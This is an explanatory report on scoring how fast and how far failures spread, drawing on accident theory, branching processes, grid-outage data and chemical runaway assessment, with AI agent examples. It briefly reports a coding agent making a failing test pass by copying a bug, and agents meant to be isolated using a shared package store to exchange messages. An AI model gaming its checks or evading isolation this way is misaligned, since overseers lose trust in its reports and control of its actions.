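The date change in 2000 tested how well people judge coupling by inspection. Many had feared that computers unable to handle the new date would set off failures around the world. Some computers failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. The test is imperfect because extensive repairs beforehand had left fewer failures to interact.

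### Tests in refineries and an office

Frederick Wolf made the best-known attempt to test the theory with accident data, in a study of American oil refineries. He measured each refinery's complexity by counting its processing units, pipes and connection points, then using those counts to estimate the maximum number of states the refinery could be in (Sammarco, 2005, *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*).

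To assess coupling, Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, looked at the resources available to 70 refineries between 1993 and 1997. Wolf found a relationship between resources and accidental releases of hazardous substances, with a p-value of 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong about one time in a hundred. According to Sammarco, the complex and tightly coupled refineries had more releases, fires and explosions.

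Wolf's results are some evidence that slack matters. They also suggest that managers can tighten a plant's coupling by cutting its budget, without changing the machinery. But a refinery short of money may also postpone repairs or train its staff badly, which would cause more leaks even if no failure ever spread. Size and age could confound the results too, because a large, old refinery has more worn valves that can leak. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) quotes Hopkins on a study of American refineries in which the largest and most complex were also the oldest.

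The number of releases is also a poor match for the theory, because it mostly reflects how often accidents start, while coupling should mainly affect how far they spread. A closer test would take similar initial faults at different refineries and compare how many other units each fault reached.

*Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) reported that there had been very few tests of the theory since Perrow's book came out 17 years earlier.

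Sammarco, who worked on mine safety for the US government, tried to extend the theory to computer systems. Thirty-two volunteers used two versions of a simulated office lighting system, one more complex than the other, and rated how predictable, observable and usable each version was. Sammarco also drew a diagram of how the system's parts depended on each other, and calculated 15 measures of complexity from it.

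The volunteers noticed the difference. In the first scenario, their median predictability rating was 2.42 out of 5 for the complex version and 4.38 for the simpler one. Five of the 15 measures correlated with the ratings, and the strongest correlation was with the number of independent paths through the diagram.

So an analyst can count some kinds of complexity before anyone builds the system. But the measures covered only three of the 13 properties that Sammarco took from Perrow, all of them signs of complexity, and didn't capture delay or slack. The experiment measured what users thought of a lighting system, so it can't show whether the complex version would have had more accidents.

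### Organisations that avoid accidents

High-reliability theory comes from researchers who studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including two aircraft carriers, air traffic control and firefighting teams. These organisations make safety a clear priority, train constantly, and keep spare equipment and people. They also let junior staff act on their own, so that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

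Perrow thought that complex, tightly coupled systems pose a dilemma with no clear solution. Tight coupling calls for quick decisions from top managers, because only they see the whole system, but complexity calls for decisions by the people close to the equipment, because only they can make sense of small, strange failures. High-reliability researchers believe that an organisation can do both if central training gives everyone the same goals. If they are right, a score that covers only the equipment will overstate the risk in a well-run organisation.

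Dulac and colleagues answer that the researchers picked systems that were never tightly coupled. The researchers studied carriers in peacetime, when a ship can delay aircraft or send them elsewhere. The same ship would presumably have much less slack in a war.

Dulac and colleagues also object to how the researchers identify a reliable organisation. Under one test, an organisation is highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not. Since a dangerous activity could fail at almost any second, nearly every organisation still in business would pass. The critics prefer accident rates for a given activity, and carrier landings do fairly badly on that measure.

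Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile normal accident theory with high-reliability theory by looking at how organisations change over time. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarise the argument, an organisation starts out closely coordinated, with procedures that people follow, which is the period high-reliability theory describes. Staff then find quicker ways to work and gradually stop following the written rules, which Scott Snook called "practical drift". Nothing goes wrong until an unusual event forces everyone to coordinate closely again. By then they are out of practice, and the system becomes too confusing to control, resulting in the kind of normal accident Perrow described.

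Shrivastava and colleagues also argue that an accident can be inevitable without mattering in practice. If a plant averages one system accident every 10,000 years and runs for 40 years, it has about a 0.4% chance of having one.

This account makes scoring harder, because the written procedures show how the organisation worked at the start, and ordinary work may look loosely coupled until an emergency tightens it. Snook also uses "coupling" in a different sense, to describe how closely people follow written procedures rather than how much time a system leaves them to respond. Reactor operators who ignore the procedures don't get any more time before the core overheats.

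### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that scoring the parts of a system misses the way many accidents happen. The Mars Polar Lander is one of her examples. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced stray signals, which the software treated as a sign of landing. The software shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked correctly, but the designers hadn't considered how the two would interact.

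In Leveson's STAMP model, safety depends on keeping a system within certain limits, such as the maximum pressure in a chemical reactor. An accident happens when the system's controls fail to enforce those limits. The controls include managers, regulators and procedures as well as valves and software.

Engineers apply the model through system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). They start with the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each control action, they ask whether it could cause danger if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, they look for why that might happen.

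For the airline, one limit might be that agents never quote an unchecked fare rule. The analysts would find that no one has to approve new entries in the shared memory, or that the person who does reads them only on Fridays. Speed matters because approval is useless once the agents have used the entry. But nobody has to give the airline a coupling score, and the analysis leads directly to a fix.

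Leveson and her co-authors also find Perrow too pessimistic. They say he considers only one engineering remedy, adding backups, which makes a system more complex. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for instance, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system, or loosen the links between its parts.

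*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* applies a similar approach to AI. Analysts trace each failure backwards to its causes and forwards to its effects on a diagram of decisions by people and machines. For example, the paper's runway scheduler might keep changing its recommended landing order because of tiny changes in the data. Adding a component that ignores small changes would stop the instability there.

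This kind of analysis seems better than a score for deciding how to redesign a system, but less helpful for setting priorities. A developer who uses it to find forty dangerous control actions still needs another way to decide which to fix first.

### An early scheme for AI

Williams and Yampolskiy did try to rate coupling for AI systems. Their 2021 scheme starts with four indicators of whether people could step in before a malfunction becomes an accident. One of their worked examples is a robot vacuum cleaner:

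| Indicator | What the assessor records | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| **Time delay** | Rough time before the AI's output has a significant effect | Seconds |
| **Observability** | 0 for a black box, 5 if its workings are easy to understand | 3 |
| **Human attention** | Hours of monitoring a day, or the time between checks | Intermittent, weeks |
| **Correctability** | 0 if operators cannot correct a failure, 5 if it is trivial | 5 |

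The assessor then lists the things the AI controls. For each one, they estimate the most damage a malicious person could do with it, and look up the risk of a system accident in this table:

| Coupling | Linear | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium |

Williams and Yampolskiy rate the coupling of a robot vacuum's movement as medium, because the robot constantly senses its surroundings and a small change in the room can alter its path. They rate the complexity as moderate, because the owner may not understand the route. Their table therefore gives a medium accident risk, although they estimate the worst damage at $200.

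Williams and Yampolskiy cite dams as tightly coupled and linear, which is also "medium" in the table. A failed dam can drown a town, so a developer who ranked systems by this table alone would make a serious mistake. At best, the table shows how easily a system could have a fast and confusing accident, not how much harm the accident would do, although the paper's caption describes the result as the accident's severity.

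Elsewhere the paper separates the two. It records maximum damage in its own column and says that whether a system needs safeguards depends on how much damage it could do. But damage is also hard to estimate. After writing the example, Williams and Yampolskiy added a note about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor. Paramedics had to free the person, which was more harm than they had thought such a robot could do.

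Two assessors could reasonably rate the airline's shared memory very differently. One might rate the coupling as medium, because staff can switch off the agents, and the interactions as linear, because one bad entry simply produces many bad answers. The table's rating is then "low". The other might rate the coupling as high, because agents use new entries immediately, and the interactions as complex, because agents also write to the memory. The rating is then "catastrophic". Williams and Yampolskiy call the classification of coupling "nebulous", and use only three levels because finer ones would probably be arbitrary.

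Time delay and human attention are more promising because the assessor records them in ordinary units. If agents act within seconds and staff check them once a week, the problem is obvious without a table. The paper sensibly recommends extra oversight when the delay is very short and people either cannot see the system well or rarely look at it, unless the effects are trivial. But the delay is measured only up to the first effect, so, like NVIDIA's speed-of-onset score, it misses later growth.

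### What newer work on AI adds

Recent papers have mostly moved attention from the AI model to the organisation around it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks describe a component, so good results can't establish that the whole system is safe. They also argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters, but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. They reject the idea that these disasters came from unforeseeable interactions.

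Hopkins (2001) had reached a similar conclusion about Perrow's main example, arguing in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident and that management failures readily explain it. The ignored memo about Davis-Besse supports this view. Perrow himself excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* from his list of system accidents because he considers them avoidable mistakes.

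These criticisms are strongest against the claim that some accidents are inevitable. They are weaker against the narrower idea that matters for ranking, that people have less chance to contain a failure when it spreads quickly. Better managers might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, but once it began, the operators still had very little time to contain it.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea of drift to AI companies. They argue that commercial pressure and a run of releases without disaster can make companies accept warning signs as normal, even while staff complete every safety procedure. Their argument is a good reason to check how people actually work before rating a system. However, the paper examines three well-documented disasters and no organisations that drifted without one. Its cases therefore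 show how drift works but not how often it ends badly, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge.

In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) propose multiplying the usual risk estimate by a factor for how well the AI, its operators and the organisation work together. The factor is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, and a value above 1 means that a poor fit increases it.

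Their example is an AI system that helps operators refuel ships with liquid hydrogen by predicting whether leaked gas will become flammable within 200 seconds. Adding monitors for the AI would normally lower the calculated risk, but the calculation can easily overlook how operators and procedures fit with the monitors, which the new factor is meant to include. However, the comparison is qualitative, so no accident data supports the factor's range of 0 to 2.

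The factor also can't change the order of failures within one system if it applies equally to all of them. With a factor of 1.5, risks of 10 and 4 become 15 and 6. The factor could help a developer choose between two designs, but ranking the failures within one design would require a separate factor for each failure.

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) call the level of interconnection between AI and other systems a central factor in assessing cascades, and expect less severe risks from an AI system in a closed environment. Developers can at least list a system's connections. The airline could record which agents read the shared memory, use its logs to time how long a new entry takes to reach a customer, and run a drill to see how long staff take to find and delete a bad one. Two assessors with the same records should arrive at nearly the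 same figures, even if they disagree about whether to call the coupling "medium" or "high".

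## How are cascades and runaway loops put into numbers?

An airline that knows how many agents read a new memory entry, and how soon, can start to forecast how far an error will spread. The usual tool is a branching process, a model in which each member of a population produces a random number of offspring. Researchers have long used it to study family trees and epidemics. Here each member is a failure, and its offspring are the further failures it causes.

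### How far one failure spreads

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new failures that one failure directly causes. If R is 0.5, one wrong answer leads on average to half a further wrong answer, that half leads to a quarter, and so on. The expected total, counting the first failure, is 1 + R + R² + R³ and so on. As long as R is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − R):

| R | Expected total number of failures |
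|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

In *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, Russo (2026) uses these figures to explain how faults might spread between changes that AI coding agents make to the same software. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 adds eight failures, while the much smaller step from 0.9 to 0.99 adds ninety.

The analyst has to decide what counts as an offspring. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies the formula to AI agents that create other agents, and counts only the new agents that inherit the authority to act. An agent that creates ten helpers, each with a 5% chance of receiving authority, has an R of 0.5. Counting every helper would give an R of 10.

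The average is also a poor guide to any single case. Suppose each failure has many small, separate chances of causing another, so the number it directly causes follows a Poisson distribution. At an R of 0.9, 41% of failures cause no others, and more than half of chains end after one or two failures, counting the first. A few very long chains raise the average to ten. An assessor who has seen only a handful of these failures could easily conclude that they don't spread.

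When R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and growth can continue until something stops it. But growth isn't certain, because the first failure may happen to cause no others. A chain dies out only if every chain started by its offspring also dies out. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the chance S that a failure takes off therefore satisfies S = 1 − e^(−RS). S is about 18% at an R of 1.1 and 58% at 1.5. If ten such failures start each year at an R of 1.1, the chance that at least one takes off is about 86%. At an R of 0.9, some chains will still be long, but all will eventually end.

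The same equation also determines how much damage a failure does once it takes off. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) uses it to calculate the share of a large random network that is connected in one piece. A failure that takes off by spreading along random links reaches that share of the parts. When R rises from 1.1 to 1.5, the chance that a failure takes off rises from 18% to 58%, and so does the share of the system that fails if it takes off. The average share lost per starting failure therefore rises elevenfold, from about 3% to 34%.

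This is awkward for a risk matrix, because the assessor picks likelihood and severity separately, and a change in R affects both. An assessor who raises the severity of a spreading failure but not its likelihood captures only a threefold increase instead of the full elevenfold one.

### Loop gain

R suits failures that an analyst can count. For quantities that vary continuously, such as a temperature or a price, engineers use the loop gain, g, which is the share of a change that returns after one trip round a loop. The arithmetic is the same as for R: an initial change of 1 comes back as g, then as g², and so on, and the total is 1/(1 − g) if g is below 1.

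Suppose the wrong fare rule in the airline's shared memory would mislead 100 customers by itself. The agents save those answers, which mislead 60 more customers, and the answers to those 60 mislead another 36. The gain is 0.6, and the total is 100/(1 − 0.6), or 250 customers. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) gives the equivalent formula for events such as earthquakes and infections, where some events arrive from outside at a steady rate and each can trigger more. The long-run rate of events is the outside rate divided by 1 − R.

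A damping loop has a negative gain. If g is −0.5, an initial change of 1 settles at 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

A reinforcing loop with a gain of 0.3 makes a failure about 1.4 times as large and then stops. Assessors who could only answer yes or no to whether a failure "feeds on itself" would put that loop in the same group as one with a gain of 2. Part of the debate about AI speeding up its own development is about whether the gain is above or below 1.

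Loops with gains just below and just above 1 can look alike for a long time. After the original change and its first nine returns, the total is 9.6 with a gain of 0.99 and 10.5 with a gain of 1.01. The first total will eventually level off at 100, while the second will keep growing without limit.

### Speed and response time

Neither R nor g says how soon the next failure arrives. If a failure doubles in size every D hours, and people take T hours to stop its growth, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D). The response time T includes the time to notice the failure. Here are three invented cases:

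| Case | Doubling time (D) | Response time (T) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast failure, staff on duty** | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16-fold |
| **Fast failure, staff away** | 1 hour | 24 hours | About 17 million-fold |
| **Slow failure, rare checks** | 1 week | 12 weeks | About 4,000-fold |

Most companies have too few customers for an error to grow 17 million-fold. If the airline has 50,000 customers and starts with one wrong answer, the error reaches all of them within 16 hours, so responding after 20 hours is no better than responding after 24.

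The slow failure takes 168 times as long to double as the fast one, yet it grows far more than the fast failure does with staff on duty. Rating them on speed alone would put them in the wrong order. The ranking depends on T relative to D, so developers need to record T as well as the doubling time.

Because growth is exponential, small errors in D have large effects. If the doubling time is 1.2 hours rather than 1 hour, a failure grows about 1 million-fold during a 24-hour response instead of 17 million-fold, so a 20% error in D changes the result sixteenfold. The total is easier to forecast if staff tend to notice a failure at a certain size. Suppose complaints attract attention at about 1,000 wrong answers, and finding and deleting the entry takes four more hours. With a one-hour doubling time, the total is then about 16,000, however long the error took to reach the first thousand.

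Kolt and colleagues see a related problem for regulators. The case for strong intervention can weaken over time, even as information improves. For example, closing borders may contain a pandemic in its first weeks, when little is known about it, but achieve much less after it has spread.

The doubling time depends on R and on the typical delay between a failure and the ones it causes. In the simplest of Sornette's models, the growth rate is (R − 1) divided by that delay, which makes the doubling time about 0.69 times the delay divided by (R − 1). With a delay of one hour, an R of 1.5 gives a doubling time of 1.4 hours and an R of 1.1 gives 6.9 hours. With a delay of five minutes, an R of 1.1 gives a doubling time of 35 minutes, so a failure with a lower R can escalate faster than one with a higher R.

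### Links that spread failure and links that absorb it

In Russo's model, R is the chance that a fault crosses a link, multiplied by the number of onward links from the part it reaches. That number can be far higher than the average number of links per part, because following a link tends to lead to a well-connected part. Your friends tend to have more friends than you do for the same reason.

Russo looked at 33,105 changes that AI agents submitted to 2,731 public software projects, and treated two changes as linked if they were open at the same time and touched the same file. The average change had 2.6 links, but a change at the end of a randomly chosen link had about 108 other links. Thirteen projects, which held 42.5% of all the changes, were so densely linked that in the study's model a fault would keep spreading if it crossed just one link in twenty. Nobody has measured how often faults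 cross these links, so the figures describe the opportunity for spread and not its rate.

In a model like this, more links always help a failure spread. Watts studied a different rule, in which each part of a network fails once a set fraction of its neighbours has failed. The rule fits people copying a fashion, and perhaps agents that check a claim against several sources.

If a part fails once 18% of its neighbours have failed, a part with five neighbours fails as soon as one does, because one in five is 20%. A part with six neighbours can survive one failure, since one in six is about 17%. Adding links to a sparse network lets failures spread further, but adding more to a dense one helps each part withstand its neighbours' failures. At this threshold, a cascade can spread through the whole network only if the average number of links per part is roughly between one and six.

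The upper end of that range is the worrying one. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks with an average of 6.14 links per node. Almost every starting failure died out quickly, but one brought down the entire network, and nothing distinguished it in advance. A developer who had seen only the other 999 would have had good evidence for rating the failure mode as minor.

Which parts to protect also depends on how densely the network is linked. In a sparse network, the best-connected parts start a disproportionate share of the big cascades. In a dense network, having more links raises a part's chance of starting one by much less, and parts with an average number of links start more of the big cascades because there are more of them.

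*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares the two kinds of spread. On a network where each node has ten links on average, an epidemic can spread widely if its chance of crossing each link is above 10%, while a threshold cascade can do so only if the threshold is below 10%. A ranking therefore has to consider how agents accept information as well as how many connections they have. Extra links make the error worse if the airline's agents accept any entry in the shared memory, but extra links to independent sources may contain the error if the agents accept a rule only when a fifth of their sources agree.

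The theoretical boundaries are not safe operating limits either. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports simulations of 10,000-part networks in which single failures set off network-wide cascades well inside the region where Watts's theory predicts none.

### Two networks that need each other

Some systems consist of networks that depend on each other. For example, power stations need a communications network to control them, and that network needs electricity. Kolt and colleagues give the example of power cuts that cause internet outages, which then cause further power cuts.

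*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) gives a simple model of this with two networks, A and B. Each part of A depends on one part of B, and the reverse. Any part works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Removing some parts of A at random makes their partners in B fail. This cuts off other parts of B, whose partners in A then fail, and so on until no more parts fail. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), an overview, describes this process as a feedback mechanism, so the same event is both a cascade and a loop.

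The pair is much more fragile than either network would be alone. If the links are random and each part has four on average, a single network keeps a connected core until about 75% of its parts have failed. By Buldyrev and colleagues' formula, the interdependent pair collapses after about 39%.

The pair also collapses with less warning. A single network's connected core shrinks gradually to nothing, but in the pair about 31% of the parts are still working just before the tipping point and essentially none just after it. Close to that point the collapse goes through many small stages, so a cascade that appears to be running out may be about to destroy the whole system.

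A few very well-connected parts make a single network more robust to random failures, but they make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable, because a well-connected part in one may depend on a poorly connected part in the other. *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites a result by Parshani, Buldyrev and Shlomo Havlin that weaker coupling between the networks turns an abrupt collapse into a gradual one.

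These results are for idealised random networks in which every part has exactly one partner, whereas a real control room may have batteries to keep it running in a power cut. The percentages therefore don't belong in a risk register. The useful lesson is that harm that grows in proportion to the size of small failures may not do so for larger ones.

### Estimating R from power-outage records

Power grids have some of the best data on real cascades. In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) used ten years of records from a North American utility, covering 8,864 transmission line outages. They call cascading the usual mechanism of large blackouts, such as the one in August 2003 that hit an area of north-eastern America with 50 million people.

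The records give the minute at which each line failed but don't identify which outage caused which. Dobson and Carreras therefore grouped them by time. A gap of more than an hour started a new cascade, because operators usually finish their response within an hour. A gap of more than a minute started a new stage within the same cascade. This produced 5,227 cascades, most of them very short. They then divided the number of outages in each stage by the number in the stage before:

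| Stage | Outages | Outages per outage in the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 6,254 | |
| 1 | 1,143 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 434 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 227 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 155 | 0.68 |

After that the ratio is noisy but seems to level off at about 0.75. A single R for the whole data set (all the later outages divided by all the outages) would be 0.29, which would badly understate the long cascades. At 0.29 each outage leads, directly or indirectly, to an average of 0.4 more, compared with three more at 0.75.

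One explanation for the rise is that each outage weakens the grid and makes the next more likely. But the same pattern could appear even if R never changes within a cascade. If R is higher on stormy days, the cascades that reach later stages will mostly be the stormy ones. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found that over 14 years of outages, cascades reached ten or more stages 3.7% of the time during storms and 0.4% otherwise. Both explanations may be partly right.

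Dobson and Carreras put the changing ratios into a branching process, and the predicted distribution of cascade sizes closely matched the recorded one. They used the same ten years for the estimates and the check, which is a weaker test than forecasting a new year. They also calculated that reducing spread would help most in the early stages.

Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, studied a smaller grid of about 200 lines, which had 396 outages in nine years. Of these, 100 came after the first stage, so they estimated R as 100/396, or 0.25. With only one year of data, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.14.

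Even so, given good figures for how cascades start, a year of data and an estimate of R predicted the chance of losing more than five lines as precisely as nine years of counting such events. This is probably the best reason to estimate R, since the most harmful failures have the fewest examples to count. Dobson later calculated, however, that it still takes about 1,000 recorded cascades to estimate the chance of a large one to within a factor of 1.5.

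AI developers would also need to record failures that triggered no others. If a single incident grows from one failure to 250, the other 249 count as offspring, so the method gives 249/250, or 0.996, whatever the true value is. A database of mostly serious incidents would similarly push the estimate towards 1.

### Estimates near the threshold

An error in R matters most when R is near 1, which is also when R is hardest to estimate. With Ren and Dobson's error of 0.14, an R of 0.25 gives an expected total of 1.1 to 1.6 failures per starting failure, while an R of 0.9 gives a total of about 4 or more, with no upper limit.

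Sornette simulated a process whose true R was 1.10 for more than half of the record. Fitting the growth curve at three moments in the same episode gave estimates of 1.41, 1.21 and 1.32 for R. The first implies a growth rate four times the real one. A better method works out the probable parent of each event. To have an even chance of detecting that R is above 1, it still needs about 2,000 events with visible offspring if the true R is 1.05, and about 6,000 if it is 1.03.

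A short record is usually too little to separate R from the typical delay between a failure and its offspring, because a high R with long delays looks much like a low R with short ones. But Sornette also finds that the growth rate can be estimated almost as accurately without knowing the delay as with it. A developer can therefore estimate how fast a failure doubles without first determining R, as long as the growth lasts long enough to measure.

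R can also change during an event. In another of Sornette's simulations, R was 0.65 except for a spell at 1.35. A model that assumed a constant R typically estimated it at 0.96, which would suggest a system always close to runaway growth, when it was actually safe most of the time and briefly out of control. Near the end of an event, R can look too high. In South Korea's 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS, hospital transmission had collapsed by 28 May, according to Sornette's reconstruction. Case numbers had not yet peaked, and the standard measure of R took another two weeks or so to fall below 1. Used in real time, Sornette's method would have shown the collapse only a few days before the standard one. People fighting a growing failure may therefore have stopped it well before their figures show it.

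### Recovery, saturation and hidden routes

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how errors pass between AI agents and includes a rate at which agents recover. An error grows at first only if spread outweighs recovery, so an analyst who measured only spread would mistake some shrinking errors for runaway ones.

A cascade also slows as it uses up the parts that can still fail. If R is 1.5 at the start, it falls to 1 once a third of the parts have failed, because only two-thirds of the attempts to spread then reach a working part. The cascade continues past that point because many existing failures are still causing others, and it ends at the 58% given by the take-off equation. Saturation also distorts estimates of R, which can appear to fall during a large blackout only because fewer lines are left to fail. *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure* (Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki,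 2010) modifies the usual estimator to allow for this.

Estimates of R are too low when they leave out a route by which failures spread. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) jointly tracked line outages, lost customer load and the isolation of parts of the grid in a simulation. The simulated grid was closer to the threshold than it appeared when the analysis ignored how one kind of failure affected another.

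A wiring diagram may not show the missing routes. The full title of *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) adds that this graph "is not the actual grid topology", meaning that the next line to fail is often not a neighbour on the map. AI agents can also create their own routes. Russo mentions an incident in July 2026 in which agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared store of software packages as a message board.

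Dobson's method can also miss very fast spread, because it treats everything within a minute as simultaneous. It counts a chain of outages lasting 20 seconds as one starting event. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) proposes a separate index for these fast chains and tests it on data from two US grid operators. Logs of AI agents would need timestamps much finer than a minute to capture spread this fast.

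### Is it a cascade or a common cause?

A method based only on timing can't distinguish a cascade from failures that share a common cause. If a storm knocks out six lines in an hour, the method will count a cascade even if no line affected another. Ren and Dobson say their model doesn't mean that each "parent" outage causes its "children", only that the numbers match what cascades produce. Their data include a common cause, a fault at a junction that disconnects every line attached to it at once.

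The resulting error can be very large. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) simulated events that never triggered each other, so the true R was 0. The background rate switched between levels, as when a quiet trading day follows a busy one. Fitting the standard model, which assumes a constant background rate, gave an R close to 1.

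Filimonov and Sornette were responding to researchers who had estimated an R near 1 for financial trading and concluded that markets are always close to instability. They argued that shifts in background conditions, among other problems, undermined this claim. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) describes the same bias in earthquake research, where analysts who ignored differences in background activity between places also got values too close to 1.

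The obvious equivalent for AI incidents is a faulty model update. If it makes a hundred customers' agents fail on the same afternoon, the failures will cluster in time even if the agents have never exchanged a message.

Timing can still help separate the two explanations if the analyst tests both. Failures from an outside cause arrive regardless of earlier failures, while failures triggered by earlier ones follow them after a typical delay. Sornette fitted two equally flexible models, one with a temporary rise in spread and one with a temporary rise in outside failures, and selected the one that fit the data better. When the surge came from outside, this method wrongly indicated runaway spread less than 1% of the time. However, it becomes unreliable if the analyst assumes the wrong delay.

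Russo suggests a more practical test, which is to repair the original fault and see what remains. In a made-up example, one coding agent mistakenly changes a billing program so that a billing period no longer includes its last day. A second agent's test then fails, and the agent makes it pass by leaving out the last day in its own code too. The fault has now spread, because restoring the first piece of code no longer fixes the program, which counts 30 days in March. If the second agent had changed nothing, its test would have passed again after the repair, and the two failures would have had a common cause.

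By that standard, the airline's wrong fare rule is a common cause as long as the agents only read it, even though one entry leads to hundreds of wrong answers. In that case, deleting the entry ends the problem. Once the agents save their own answers, the error can survive the deletion, and staff have to find every copy.

The two can also reinforce each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents that share a model's blind spots are less able to correct errors they receive from one another. If a checking agent normally stops half of the errors passed to it but misses all of those that come from a shared blind spot, R for those errors is twice as high, so an R of 0.6 measured on ordinary mistakes would become 1.2.

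## Which industries already score speed or self-propagation?

Chemical engineers, flu planners and cybersecurity agencies already consider speed or spread when they rank dangers. Nuclear and financial regulators have rules meant to stop failures from feeding on themselves. Most of these methods rest on sound physics or statistics, but there is much less evidence that they prevent accidents, partly because nobody can count the accidents they prevented.

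### Chemical reactors

Many chemical reactions release heat, and heat makes most reactions go faster. A reactor's cooling system normally removes the heat as fast as the reaction produces it. If the cooling fails, the mixture warms up, the reaction speeds up, and the extra heat speeds it up further. Engineers call this thermal runaway.

They have no direct measure of how likely a runaway is, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Assessment of runaway probability*. Instead, they judge the chance of avoiding one from the time available to intervene. The process safety specialist Francis Stoessel (2020), in *Thermal Process Safety*, gives these bands for a reactor that has lost its cooling:

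| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** (temperature rise) | Under 50 °C, no pressure | 50–200 °C | Over 200 °C |
| **Likelihood** (time until the runaway is fastest) | 24 hours or more | 8–24 hours | 8 hours or less |

Temperature stands for severity because a hotter mixture produces more pressure and does more damage. For a simple reaction, the time in seconds is roughly 8.3 × c × K² / (q × E). Here c is the mixture's heat capacity, K is its starting temperature in kelvins, q is the heat it gives off per kilogram at that temperature, and E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly warming speeds up the reaction.

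Stoessel quotes a sentence typical of safety reports before 1992, about a decomposition that releases 500 joules per gram and gives off 10 watts per kilogram at 150 °C. Few plant managers could have told from this whether the process was dangerous. With a heat capacity of 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, the mixture could heat up by 250 °C. It would initially warm by 18 °C an hour, and at that rate the full rise would take about 14 hours. But the reaction accelerates, and for a plausible activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole, the formula gives about 50 minutes. Stoessel rewrites the sentence in plain terms to say that a severe explosion would follow in less than an hour.

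In a fuller example, a 2,500 kg batch reacts in acetone at 40 °C while operators add one ingredient over two hours. If the cooling fails at the worst moment, 30% of the reaction is still to come. The assessment then goes as follows:

1. The whole reaction could heat the mixture by 135 °C, and a later decomposition could add 89 °C. The total is 224 °C, so severity is high.
2. The remaining 30% of the reaction would add about 41 °C, taking the mixture to 81 °C.
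3. The decomposition would need 24 hours to reach its fastest rate at 130 °C, and longer at 81 °C, so the likelihood of triggering it is low.
4. Acetone boils at 56 °C, so the mixture would boil before it reached 81 °C. Boiling carries heat away, but it could also release 203 kg of vapour, enough for a flammable cloud of nearly 5,900 cubic metres.

The reaction would give off about 200 kilowatts at the boiling point, and the plant's condenser can remove 250 kilowatts, so it should be able to turn the vapour back into liquid.

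Stoessel sorts processes into five "criticality classes" by the order in which these temperatures occur. The acetone process is in class 3, because it would boil before it got hot enough to decompose dangerously. Classes 1 and 2 need no special measures, classes 3 and 4 need technical ones such as backup cooling, and class 5 needs a redesign or emergency measures. One class 5 reaction runs at 30 °C but would reach 200 °C if someone added all the feed at once, and its decomposition becomes dangerous at 90 °C. Stoessel recommends physically limiting the flow of feed, which leaves less material to fuel a runaway.

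The "likelihood" in this method leaves out how often the cooling fails, which Stoessel calculates separately. In one example, the cold water supply fails once a year, with a 20% chance that the failure comes at a dangerous stage and a 1% chance that escaping vapour ignites. This gives one explosion every 500 years. An automatic feed cut-off reduces the rate tenfold and a pressure relief valve reduces it a hundredfold, so together they lower it to one explosion every 500,000 years, provided that no common cause disables both. Stoessel counts no reduction for an operator who turns on emergency cooling after an alarm.

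The 24-hour limit is partly a convention. TÜV SÜD Schweiz's *Criticality Classes for Physical Unit Operations* (2025) extends the classes to steps without an intended reaction, and offers a limit based on the length of the process: the runaway would have to take four times as long. A ten-hour step would need a margin of 40 hours. This limit seems better suited to long operations, which give a hot mixture more time to run away.

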